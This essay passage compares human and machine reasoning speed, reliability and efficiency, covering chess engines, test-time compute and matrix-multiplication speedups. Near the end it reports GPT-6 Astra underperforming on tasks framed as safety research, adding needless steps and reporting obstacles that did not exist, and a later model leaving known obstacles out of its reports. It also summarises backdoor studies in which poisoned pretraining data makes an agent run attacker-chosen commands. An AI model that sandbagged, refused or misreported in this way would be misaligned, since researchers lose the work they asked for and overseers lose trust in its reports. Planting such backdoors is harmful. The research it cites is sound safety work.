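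A random fault has only about one chance in 7 billion of hitting Llama-7B's super weight. But a fault can make a weight very large instead of setting it to zero, and then even an ordinary weight can do a great deal of harm. In one case that Salpekar and colleagues investigated, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Once someone notices such a fault, the operator can easily fix it by comparing the weights with a stored copy and reloading them, which a surgeon cannot do for a damaged brain.

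### One brain against one server

A server with Meta's rate of interruptions would stop about once every 435 days. If each repair took a full day, the server would be available 99.8% of the time. A person is awake only about two-thirds of the time and is not at their best for all of it. For a night of routine work, the server is more dependable.

The brain is more reliable over decades, since it can work for 80 years without replacement parts. Data centres usually replace their servers after about five or six years, often because newer ones are more efficient, and many servers need repairs before then. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month at IBM, and the manufacturer had to fix many of those failures.

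Brains and machines also respond differently when their supplies fail. A server without batteries or a generator stops as soon as it loses power, but its stored files remain, and it can start again a month later. A person can live for weeks without food, but a brain that has gone without oxygen for ten minutes will probably never work normally again.

Much of the server's advantage comes from being digital. *LUMEN* (2026) explains that when a server running a language model fails, it loses the stored calculations for the conversations in progress, and the operator has to reload the model. But another server can redo those calculations from the text of the conversations. The model itself is unharmed because its weights are also stored elsewhere, which is why Hinton calls digital models immortal.

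### When every copy has the same flaw

Backups work very well against accidents that affect one machine at a time. Suppose a company keeps *n* copies of a model in different buildings, and each has a probability *p* of being lost in a given year. Suppose also that some shared cause, with probability *c*, would destroy them all. The chance of losing every copy is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed in an accident that doesn't affect the others. If there are three copies, such accidents will destroy all of them in only one year in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance per year of a single event destroying every copy, the total risk is about one in a thousand per year, and a hundred more copies would hardly reduce it.

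Computer failures often share a cause. Salpekar and colleagues report that some storage drives stopped saving new data because of a bug in their built-in software. In 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that a similar bug would make some of its drives fail after 32,768 hours of use, or about three years and nine months. Drives that a customer had switched on at the same time would have failed together, including any that held backups. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

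Copies of a language model also share the weaknesses of its weights. Yu and colleagues found that chat versions of two models had their super weights in the same positions as the originals, despite the extra training. An attacker who learned how to damage one copy would know how to damage all the others. The copies also share any fault that the model learned from bad data.

Having copies vote does not solve the problem. Bostrom's 20 poodles could outvote a bored dog because they would not all get bored at once, whereas identical copies of one poodle would all get bored together if given the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so voting can remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but not a mistake that appears in nearly every attempt.

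Copying causes this weakness in living things as well as machines. In the 1840s many Irish families depended on one variety of potato, which farmers grew from pieces of earlier potatoes. The plants were therefore genetically identical, and a single disease destroyed most of the crop.

No two people have the same brain, so a disease or a bad idea rarely affects everyone in the same way. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, and the survivors kept their societies going. People do share some weaknesses, including the need for oxygen and the biases that Sotala hopes machines could avoid. A population also loses knowledge whenever someone dies without passing it on. Copies of a model keep all its knowledge as long as one copy of the weights survives with a machine to run it.

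For now, fleets also depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips, whereas a human population replaces its own members by having children. At the failure rates *ReviveMoE* cites, half of the machines would be out of action within 14 to 34 months if every failure were permanent and nobody made repairs.

Operators could protect a fleet by running several different models on different makes of chip, and by keeping some backups offline. Aircraft makers already do something similar by equipping a plane with flight computers that have different processors and separately written programs. But different models could not average their weight changes, so operators would lose some of the shared learning that makes identical copies useful.

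## When more computing produces better reasoning

A machine that works 100 times faster than its rival can make 100 attempts at a problem while the rival makes one. The extra attempts are very valuable if the machine can recognise a correct answer. Otherwise, they may be worthless or even make its final answer worse.

### Checking, voting and long chains

Suppose a program solves a certain kind of problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and a reliable checker recognises any correct answer. The program fails only if every attempt fails, so *k* independent attempts succeed with probability

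1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. A machine that can make 100 attempts in the time a slower one makes a single attempt would therefore seem far better at the problem.

Without a checker, the machine could take a vote among its attempts. Suppose there are two possible answers and the program picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority of 101 attempts will be right only about 2% of the time, because over so many attempts the program's more likely answer nearly always wins. If the program were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 98% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any other, so voting can help a program that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes vary.

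A fast machine can also follow longer chains of reasoning, but a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If each step contains an error with probability *e*, and one error ruins the result, a chain of *n* steps is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With a 1% error rate at each step, a chain of 100 steps is correct 37% of the time. A chain of 1,000 steps is correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so a fast machine would finish sooner but almost always have the wrong answer.

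A checker can help the machine complete the long chain correctly, and it helps most if it checks each step. If it can examine only finished chains, the machine needs an average of 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps. If it catches each bad step immediately, the machine can redo that step alone and needs only about 1,010 steps. Checking each step instead of only finished chains therefore helps more than a chip 20,000 times faster would.

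These formulas assume that every problem of a given kind is equally hard and that attempts are independent. In practice, *p* varies from one problem to the next, and for some problems it is zero, for example when the program never generates the right idea. More attempts do not help with those problems.

### Positions per second in chess

Chess is the best place to separate the effects of hardware speed from those of the program, because people can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. They compare the results using Elo ratings, which predict scores from the difference between two players' ratings. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

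Most chess programs play out possible moves and replies, then estimate how good the resulting positions are. These estimates are unreliable because the rules settle who has won only at the end of a game. Programs that search further ahead depend less on the estimates.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a match between DeepMind's AlphaZero and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. Its neural network directed the search toward promising moves.

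The number of positions AlphaZero examined understates how much computing it used. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish did. The match therefore shows that a program can gain a lot by examining fewer positions more carefully, but not that a good program can manage with poor hardware.

Stockfish's developers later made a similar trade by adding a small neural network. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), versions 8 and 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second on the author's computer, while version 12, which had the network, examined about 4.6 million. The book also tests a position that version 8 had evaluated incorrectly in a game against AlphaZero. Versions 8 and 11 still rated Black slightly ahead, but version 14, which also uses a network, rated the position as equal.

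Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero's play improved more than Stockfish's when both had longer to think. The slow expert and the quick novice in the earlier example show why a better program can gain more from extra time or faster hardware. The novice considers 100 moves at each step, so a machine 100 times faster lets it search only one step further in the same time. The expert considers two moves at each step, so the same speed-up lets it search more than six steps further.

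### Turning speed into skill

A more recent chess program shows how much search can improve a weak player. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a network trained with only 6.3 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small language model. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took an estimated five seconds or less. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gain of nearly 1,600 points came from extra computing during play.

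These ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish and are not directly comparable with human ratings. But a 1,600-point gap is about as large as the gap between an ordinary club player and a program no person can beat.

Search also improves the network. In both AlphaZero and Braun's program, the network learns to predict the moves its search would choose and the results of the games it plays against itself. A better network improves the next search, which then provides better examples to learn from. This process needs no human games because the rules of chess reliably determine who won.

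AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 chips generated its practice games. A single chip would have taken more than two years to generate as many. AlphaZero began by playing at random and learned from these games, so faster hardware led to a better program by giving it more practice. People doubt that speeding up a dog's mind would produce a similar improvement.

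### New programs on old computers

The returns to extra computing shrink as a chess program gets stronger. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post, tested Stockfish 8 against copies of itself that had half as much time, then halved the time repeatedly. Each row of the selected results below has a sixteenth of the computing in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
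|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold increase in speed added 899 rating points at the bottom of the range but only 97 at the top. One possible reason is that perfect chess by both sides probably ends in a draw. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the ratings of strong players, so the small gain at the top may be due more to the nature of chess than to how thinking works in general.

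The post also estimated that a good home computer of 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, would have been fast enough for Stockfish 8 to play as well as he did. The programs people had on home computers did not reach his level until about 2006, so a better program was worth nearly ten years of hardware progress.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) describes the opposite experiment, in which Rebel 6, a leading program from the 1990s, ran on a modern processor. It could examine about 200 times as many positions per move as on a 1994 computer. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same hardware, drew 18 and lost the rest. From these games, hippke estimated that modern hardware had raised Rebel's rating from 2,415 to 2,689. Stockfish 13's rating was 3,630, so faster hardware closed only 23% of the gap between the old program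 on the old computer and the new program on the new one.

But that percentage depends on which upgrade comes first, because faster hardware appears to add little to the old program and a lot to the new one. Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move on the old computer. Stockfish 8 had a rating between 2,800 and 2,980 when it examined a similar number. The new program alone would therefore have closed between a third and a half of the gap, leaving more than half for hardware.

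Hardware and software contribute more equally over shorter periods. hippke also compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). Good home computers became about eight times faster in that time, enough to close half of the older program's 379-point deficit. The older program needed about 32 times as much computing to catch up completely.

Some argue from shrinking returns like these that faster machines will never pull far ahead. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this scenario an "intelligence fizzle", though he doesn't expect it. The argument is that most problems have exponentially many possible solutions, so each equal improvement requires several times as much computing as the last. But a small improvement in performance can be worth a great deal, and AlphaZero shows that a program can also learn to search fewer possibilities.

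### Letting language models think for longer

Language models can use extra computing while they work on a question, either by writing out more steps before they answer or by making many attempts and choosing among them. Researchers call this extra computing test-time compute.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, showed the value of both methods in September 2024. OpenAI tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered without long working, solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. Voting among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using another trained model to choose the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Each time OpenAI multiplied the test-time compute by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount.

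Most of the improvement from 12% to 74% came from training the model to reason well at length. Gaining another 19 points then took 1,000 times as many attempts. A thousandfold increase in speed would therefore have been a poor substitute for the training, though still useful to someone who needed the additional correct answers.

When a checker is available, repeated attempts can solve more programming problems, but some remain too hard. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix real software bugs and used each project's own tests to recognise a successful fix. One attempt per bug fixed 15.9% of them, and 250 attempts fixed 56%. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed virtually all of them, so the model evidently had almost no chance with many of the bugs. In tasks without automatic tests, using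 voting or trained scoring models to choose an answer stopped giving much improvement after a few hundred attempts.

### Questions that are easy for people

The best models of late 2026 solve much harder problems than these, but they still get some very easy ones wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, many with pictures. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

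The questions come in 136 groups of four similar ones. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in all. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, gave the right answer 97.8% of the time and passed 92.4% of the groups.

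If Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the groups, because 0.978^16 is 0.70. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in certain groups. This clustering makes the model more dependable on the other questions than its average suggests, but it also limits how much voting can help.

The human raters who tried the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, so Astra did better on a single attempt, even though the exam consisted of questions chosen to trip up models. If a person made mistakes at random at the raters' rate, they would get 16 answers right in a row only 21% of the time.

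Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

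A likely explanation is that extra reasoning works on whatever the model has already taken from the picture. If it has misread the colour of a letter, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong colour. With text, the model can check its answer against the original words. A person who is unsure about the neon sign can look more closely. Models in the exam had no access to code, which some of them could have used to enlarge part of the picture, so missing tools may partly explain the result. In other cases, longer thinking makes answers less accurate.

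### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest checkers are those for mathematical proofs. In the programming language Lean, people or machines can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. The program rejects a proof with even one invalid step, however persuasive the argument looks to a reader.

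In autumn 2026, AI systems used such checks on several famous problems. Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid pushed by an outside force to develop infinite values within a finite time. They also mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical papers from OpenAI, many with Lean proofs. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is closely connected to the pattern of the prime numbers.

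The proof checker Lean helps with both weaknesses of a fast but fallible reasoner. It rejects failed proofs, so a machine can make many attempts without accepting a wrong one. It can also find a mistake partway through a long proof, so the machine can repair that part and keep the rest. Without a checker, a program that gets 1% of steps wrong would almost never complete a proof of thousands of steps correctly.

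But a proof checker cannot find proofs. Lean first appeared in 2013, and mathematicians had used other checkers for decades before that. Computers were already very fast, but programming one to write down valid steps at random would never have produced a famous theorem, because the chance of success on each attempt was far too small. Language models raised that chance by learning which steps were worth trying, which made extra computing useful.

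People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will pass Lean's checks. Checking the statement is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof, since a statement may take a page and its proof may take thousands.

### Where checkers are scarce

Human experts depend on checking too. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala explains that practice improves a skill only if people find out how well they are doing. Without feedback, they may repeat the same mistakes for years. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among chess masters, mathematicians, test pilots and weather forecasters, but much less among court judges, stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

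Machines, like people, can improve through practice more easily when they can find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a judge who releases a prisoner may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. Machines can practise chess, mathematics and much of programming millions of times with reliable feedback. A fast machine could also write a million business strategies in an afternoon, but it would have no quick way to find out which was best.

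Some limits remain even with good feedback. Weather forecasts become less accurate further ahead because small errors in the initial measurements grow. If an error doubles every two days, forecasting two days further with the same accuracy requires measurements twice as precise. More computing can improve the forecast only until the measurements become the main source of error. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

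### Better chips or better algorithms

The less computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance, the greater its algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, a network that set a record for recognising images in 2012. Since then, the computing needed to train a network to AlexNet's level has fallen about threefold a year.

Measuring such progress across all of AI is difficult because tests quickly become too easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by putting model ability and test difficulty on a single scale. Chess ratings similarly use results against other opponents to compare two players who have never met. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates.

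At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a dollar buys about 7.6 times as much computing after five years. A threefold annual improvement in algorithms would multiply efficiency by 243 over the same period, and a sixfold improvement by nearly 7,800.

More computing per dollar and higher spending together multiply AI companies' computing by 3.75 each year. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms contribute a little less than half of the total growth if they improve threefold a year, and nearly 60% if they improve sixfold. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether algorithms or computing contributes more.

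Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. According to IT之家's news report on his post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"), part of his evidence is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

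Kaplan also compared models' overall ability with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
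| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but their abilities were very different. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them and still scored lower than o1 and o3. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and scientific problems and receives a reward for success. This can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

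The comparison is strong evidence that developers can improve a model a great deal without making it better at predicting text. It is weaker evidence that software matters more than hardware. Reinforcement learning also uses computing, because the model has to make many attempts at each task, and o1 and o3 use more computing for each answer than GPT-4o does. Much of the progress seems to have come from better ways to use computing, which would have been of little use without the computing to run them.

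### The computing behind better algorithms

Finding better algorithms also takes computing. Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the most informative tests often take the most computing. Companies with more chips can test more ideas. Kaplan accepts this and calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

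Past algorithmic progress happened while researchers had several times more computing each year, so its rate doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing. But it would also be wrong to credit hardware with everything researchers discovered while using it.

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips when an AI improves itself, partly because new chips take a long time to arrive. He also argued that many discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the first combustion engine at the same time. He pointed out that the chipmaker Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, which suggests that much of its progress depended on earlier results. If so, a machine that thinks faster may speed up research more than many machines working side by side would.

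Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that a shortage of computing has not yet stopped AI from speeding up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, puts the likely range at 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research.

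METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how close the company is to running short of computing power for experiments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He said METR also concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

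### Do faster brains think better?

Psychologists have long asked whether intelligent people simply have faster brains. They measure mental speed with tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. In 2008 Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon combined 172 studies covering more than 50,000 people. On average, mental speed had a correlation of about 0.24 with intelligence test scores, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in scores.

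The connection is stronger in some studies. In 2001 Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported results from about 900 Scottish people in their mid-fifties. The correlation between speed and intelligence scores was 0.31 when people had to react to a single signal and 0.49 when they had to choose among four responses. These correlations correspond to about 10% and 24% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation is not associated with speed on these tasks.

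A correlation also can't show that speed causes intelligence. Many intelligence tests have time limits, so a quick person may score higher without being able to solve harder problems. Good health or steady attention could improve both speed and reasoning. Intelligence could also partly cause speed, since someone with a better way of choosing among four buttons will press the right one sooner. In computing terms, that person's better software would make their hardware look faster.

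An experiment can test more directly whether greater mental speed causes higher intelligence. In 2018 Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues reported that giving people nicotine sped up some of their brains' responses but did not raise their scores on an intelligence test. This counts against a simple causal link, though the change in speed was small and temporary. Differences in mental speed among people are also far smaller than those between people and machines, so studies of human volunteers cannot show what a thousandfold increase would do.

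Research on experts gives a better idea of what speed could replace. Sotala describes a firefighter who led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

The firefighter did not work this out at the time. He knew from experience what a kitchen fire should be like, and he noticed that this one was different. Sotala suggests that with more time he might have worked out from the clues that the fire was below him. A novice who knew the same facts about heat, noise and basements might have worked it out too, but probably too late. A mind that knew those facts and thought a thousand times faster could have done so before the floor collapsed.

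## What unused capacity and corrupted software do to a fast machine

A fast machine can waste its speed if its program leaves most of the hardware idle. Better programming can recover that speed without new chips. If the program computes the wrong thing, faster hardware only produces the wrong result sooner.

### One calculation, from seven hours to half a second

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, measured how much speed a program can waste. They multiplied two grids of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The usual method needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, multiplications and additions. A short Python program took about seven hours. Their best version did the same amount of arithmetic on the same machine in less than half a second, more than 60,000 times faster.

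Schardl (2023), one of the researchers, gives timings in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* for the early steps of a similar exercise he uses in teaching.

| Version | Time in seconds | Times faster than the version above | Share of the machine's peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| C, with the loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.093% |
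| C, with automatic optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 0.301% |

Python is slow here because it works out what each instruction means every time the instruction runs, while a C program is translated once in advance. Reordering the loops helps because the computer stores each grid row by row and fetches numbers in blocks of eight. A program that reads along a row uses all eight numbers in a block, while one that reads down a column uses only one.

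Even the last version in the table uses less than a third of 1% of the machine's peak. Leiserson and colleagues got most of the remaining speed by using all 18 cores, cutting the grids into pieces small enough to fit in the fast memory near each core, and using instructions that multiply several numbers at once. Their best version reached about 40% of the peak.

Someone who kept the Python program and relied on better chips would wait about 27 years for the same gain, if computing per dollar kept improving 1.5-fold a year. But few people would run that program for serious work. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test in which a standard library multiplied 1,000-by-1,000 grids in about 40 milliseconds, while a simple Python loop took more than two minutes. The library's developers have already done the hard work, and any programmer can now use it with one line of code.

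### How busy AI chips are

AI companies employ specialists to speed up the matrix multiplications that take up most of training. Meta reported that its Llama 3 training run in 2024 achieved 38 to 43% of the chips' peak FLOP/s. ByteDance reported 55% for a run on 12,288 GPUs the same year. These figures exclude downtime, so a cluster that trains at 40% of peak but loses a tenth of its time to failures and restarts would average 36%.

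Most of the remaining capacity is lost to waiting. Chips have to exchange results, and a chip that finishes its share early waits for the slowest one. Some steps in a model do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the memory can't keep up with the arithmetic circuits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that a high-end GPU can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from main memory, so the chip stays busy only if it uses each number about 1,000 times. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers uses each number 4,096 times, which is more than enough to keep the chip busy.

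Writing an answer for a single user is the opposite case, because the model uses each weight only once per token. A Rubin chip can read about 38 trillion weights a second if each takes half a byte. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, that comes to 77 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the chip's peak. The operator would have to batch roughly 450 users' requests to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

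If a training run reaches 40% of the hardware's peak speed, perfect programming could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. That is useful, but tiny compared with the 60,000-fold gain in the matrix example.

### How quickly software catches up

Cannell thinks there is little slack in software generally. His main example is video games. Every few years new hardware arrived, and programmers soon found methods that made good use of it. They also reached the limits of the old hardware. He says no engineer, however clever, is likely to get the game engine Unreal Engine 5 running on a graphics card from around 2000, let alone on a 1970s Atari console. He concludes that an AI is unlikely to find a program many orders of magnitude better than existing ones, especially since evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks.

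Game programmers have an unusual advantage because they can see within seconds whether a change makes the game run faster. Home computers were fast enough to match Kasparov at chess years before the programs were good enough.

The share of peak FLOP/s also measures only how busy the circuits are, not whether the arithmetic is useful. A chip can run at 100% of its peak on a method that needs ten times as many operations as a better one. Cannell estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, took perhaps 10^25 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 used at most about ten times as much computing, yet they can do far more than GPT-4 could. The programs of GPT-4's time must have been much less efficient than they could have been.

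This doesn't refute Cannell's argument against the idea that an AI could improve itself enormously within hours or days, since thousands of researchers took several years to find the improvements. But his claim that software lags hardware only briefly looks too strong for AI.

### Ability that a model does not use

A model can also have a skill and fail to apply it. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-6 Astra behaving oddly when it helped with safety research. It added unnecessary preparations, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

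OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair used technically identical code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* ("OpenAI reveals GPT-6 Astra's abnormal behaviour"). Only the names, comments and documentation differed, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. The blogger thezvi quotes the results OpenAI published in November in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

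The code was the same, so Astra evidently had the skill to do better on the safety version. Open refusals explain little of the difference, since excluding them narrowed the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

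OpenAI found no sign that Astra had a plan to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Safety research often involves tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, that resemble requests a model should refuse. Astra also left 84% of the items undone in the capabilities version, so most of its unfinished work on either version had other causes. A faster Astra would have delivered the same incomplete work sooner, and a researcher who trusted it might have wrongly concluded that a method didn't work.

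The newer GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour of this kind. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That finding comes from a different test, but it gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

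### Poisoned training data

Language models learn largely from text on the public web, so an attacker can plant a fault in a model by publishing documents for it to learn from, which is called data poisoning. Large models might seem safer because they train on more text, so the poison makes up a smaller share of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a fault in language models of every size they tested. The fault made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The attack failed at every size with only 100 documents. The number needed did not grow with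 model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison was only 0.00016% of their training text.

Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more complicated faults. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more complicated fault, in which an AI agent runs a command chosen by an attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then gave the models the usual further training on clean data. The fault survived and was stronger in larger models. The attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts in a model with 600 million weights, 52% in one with 1.7 billion and 93% in one with 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

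Adding clean data sometimes weakens the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which small, already trained models were trained further on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Adding more clean examples weakened the fault when 500 were poisoned, but with 1,500 poisoned examples it remained strong even among 400,000 clean ones. Surprisingly, one model rarely picked up the fault unless clean examples were mixed in. The number of poisoned examples matters, but 250 is not a universal threshold.

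These faults stay hidden until something triggers them. Ordinary corruption, which makes a model worse at everything, follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly

damage = C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. So the overall damage depends on the share of bad text, and more clean text does reduce it. In simple theories of learning, a equals 2, which means that halving the corrupted share would remove three-quarters of the damage. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues offer a theory in which a falls below 2. If they are right, cleaning up part of the data helps less than the simple theories predict.

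All these experiments used models far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, some of which have trillions of weights. The trend in Hu and colleagues' results is worrying, but going from 4 billion weights to trillions is a big extrapolation.

### Models trained on junk

A model can be damaged without anyone attacking it. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four finished models further on Twitter posts. One group of models was trained on short, very popular posts, and a control group was trained on the same amount of text from long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Both groups then had the same brief training in following instructions.

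| Model and test | After long, unpopular posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school science questions | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, using information in long texts | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school science questions | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, using information in long texts | 92.9 | 88.6 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5 7B, the newer of the two in the table, lost much less than Llama 3 8B. The damage was also generally smaller when the researchers defined junk by its content instead of its length and popularity.

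In most of its mistakes, Llama answered without reasoning through the question. After instruction training on 50,000 examples, with nearly five times as much text as the junk, its science score was still 17.3 points below that of the undamaged model. If the short posts had only taught it to write short answers and left its ability to reason intact, this training should have fixed the problem.

The models in the experiment were small even by 2025 standards, and developers usually filter the text they train on. The study is good evidence that a modest amount of bad data can do lasting harm to a small model, but we can infer little from it about how the same posts would affect a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

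### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Letting a model reason for longer is the most direct way to turn speed into better answers, but it sometimes makes them worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which models became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. In one, the model must say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and the question includes an irrelevant percentage about which varieties they are. The answer is two, but a model that reasons for long enough may wrongly use the percentage to work out its answer.

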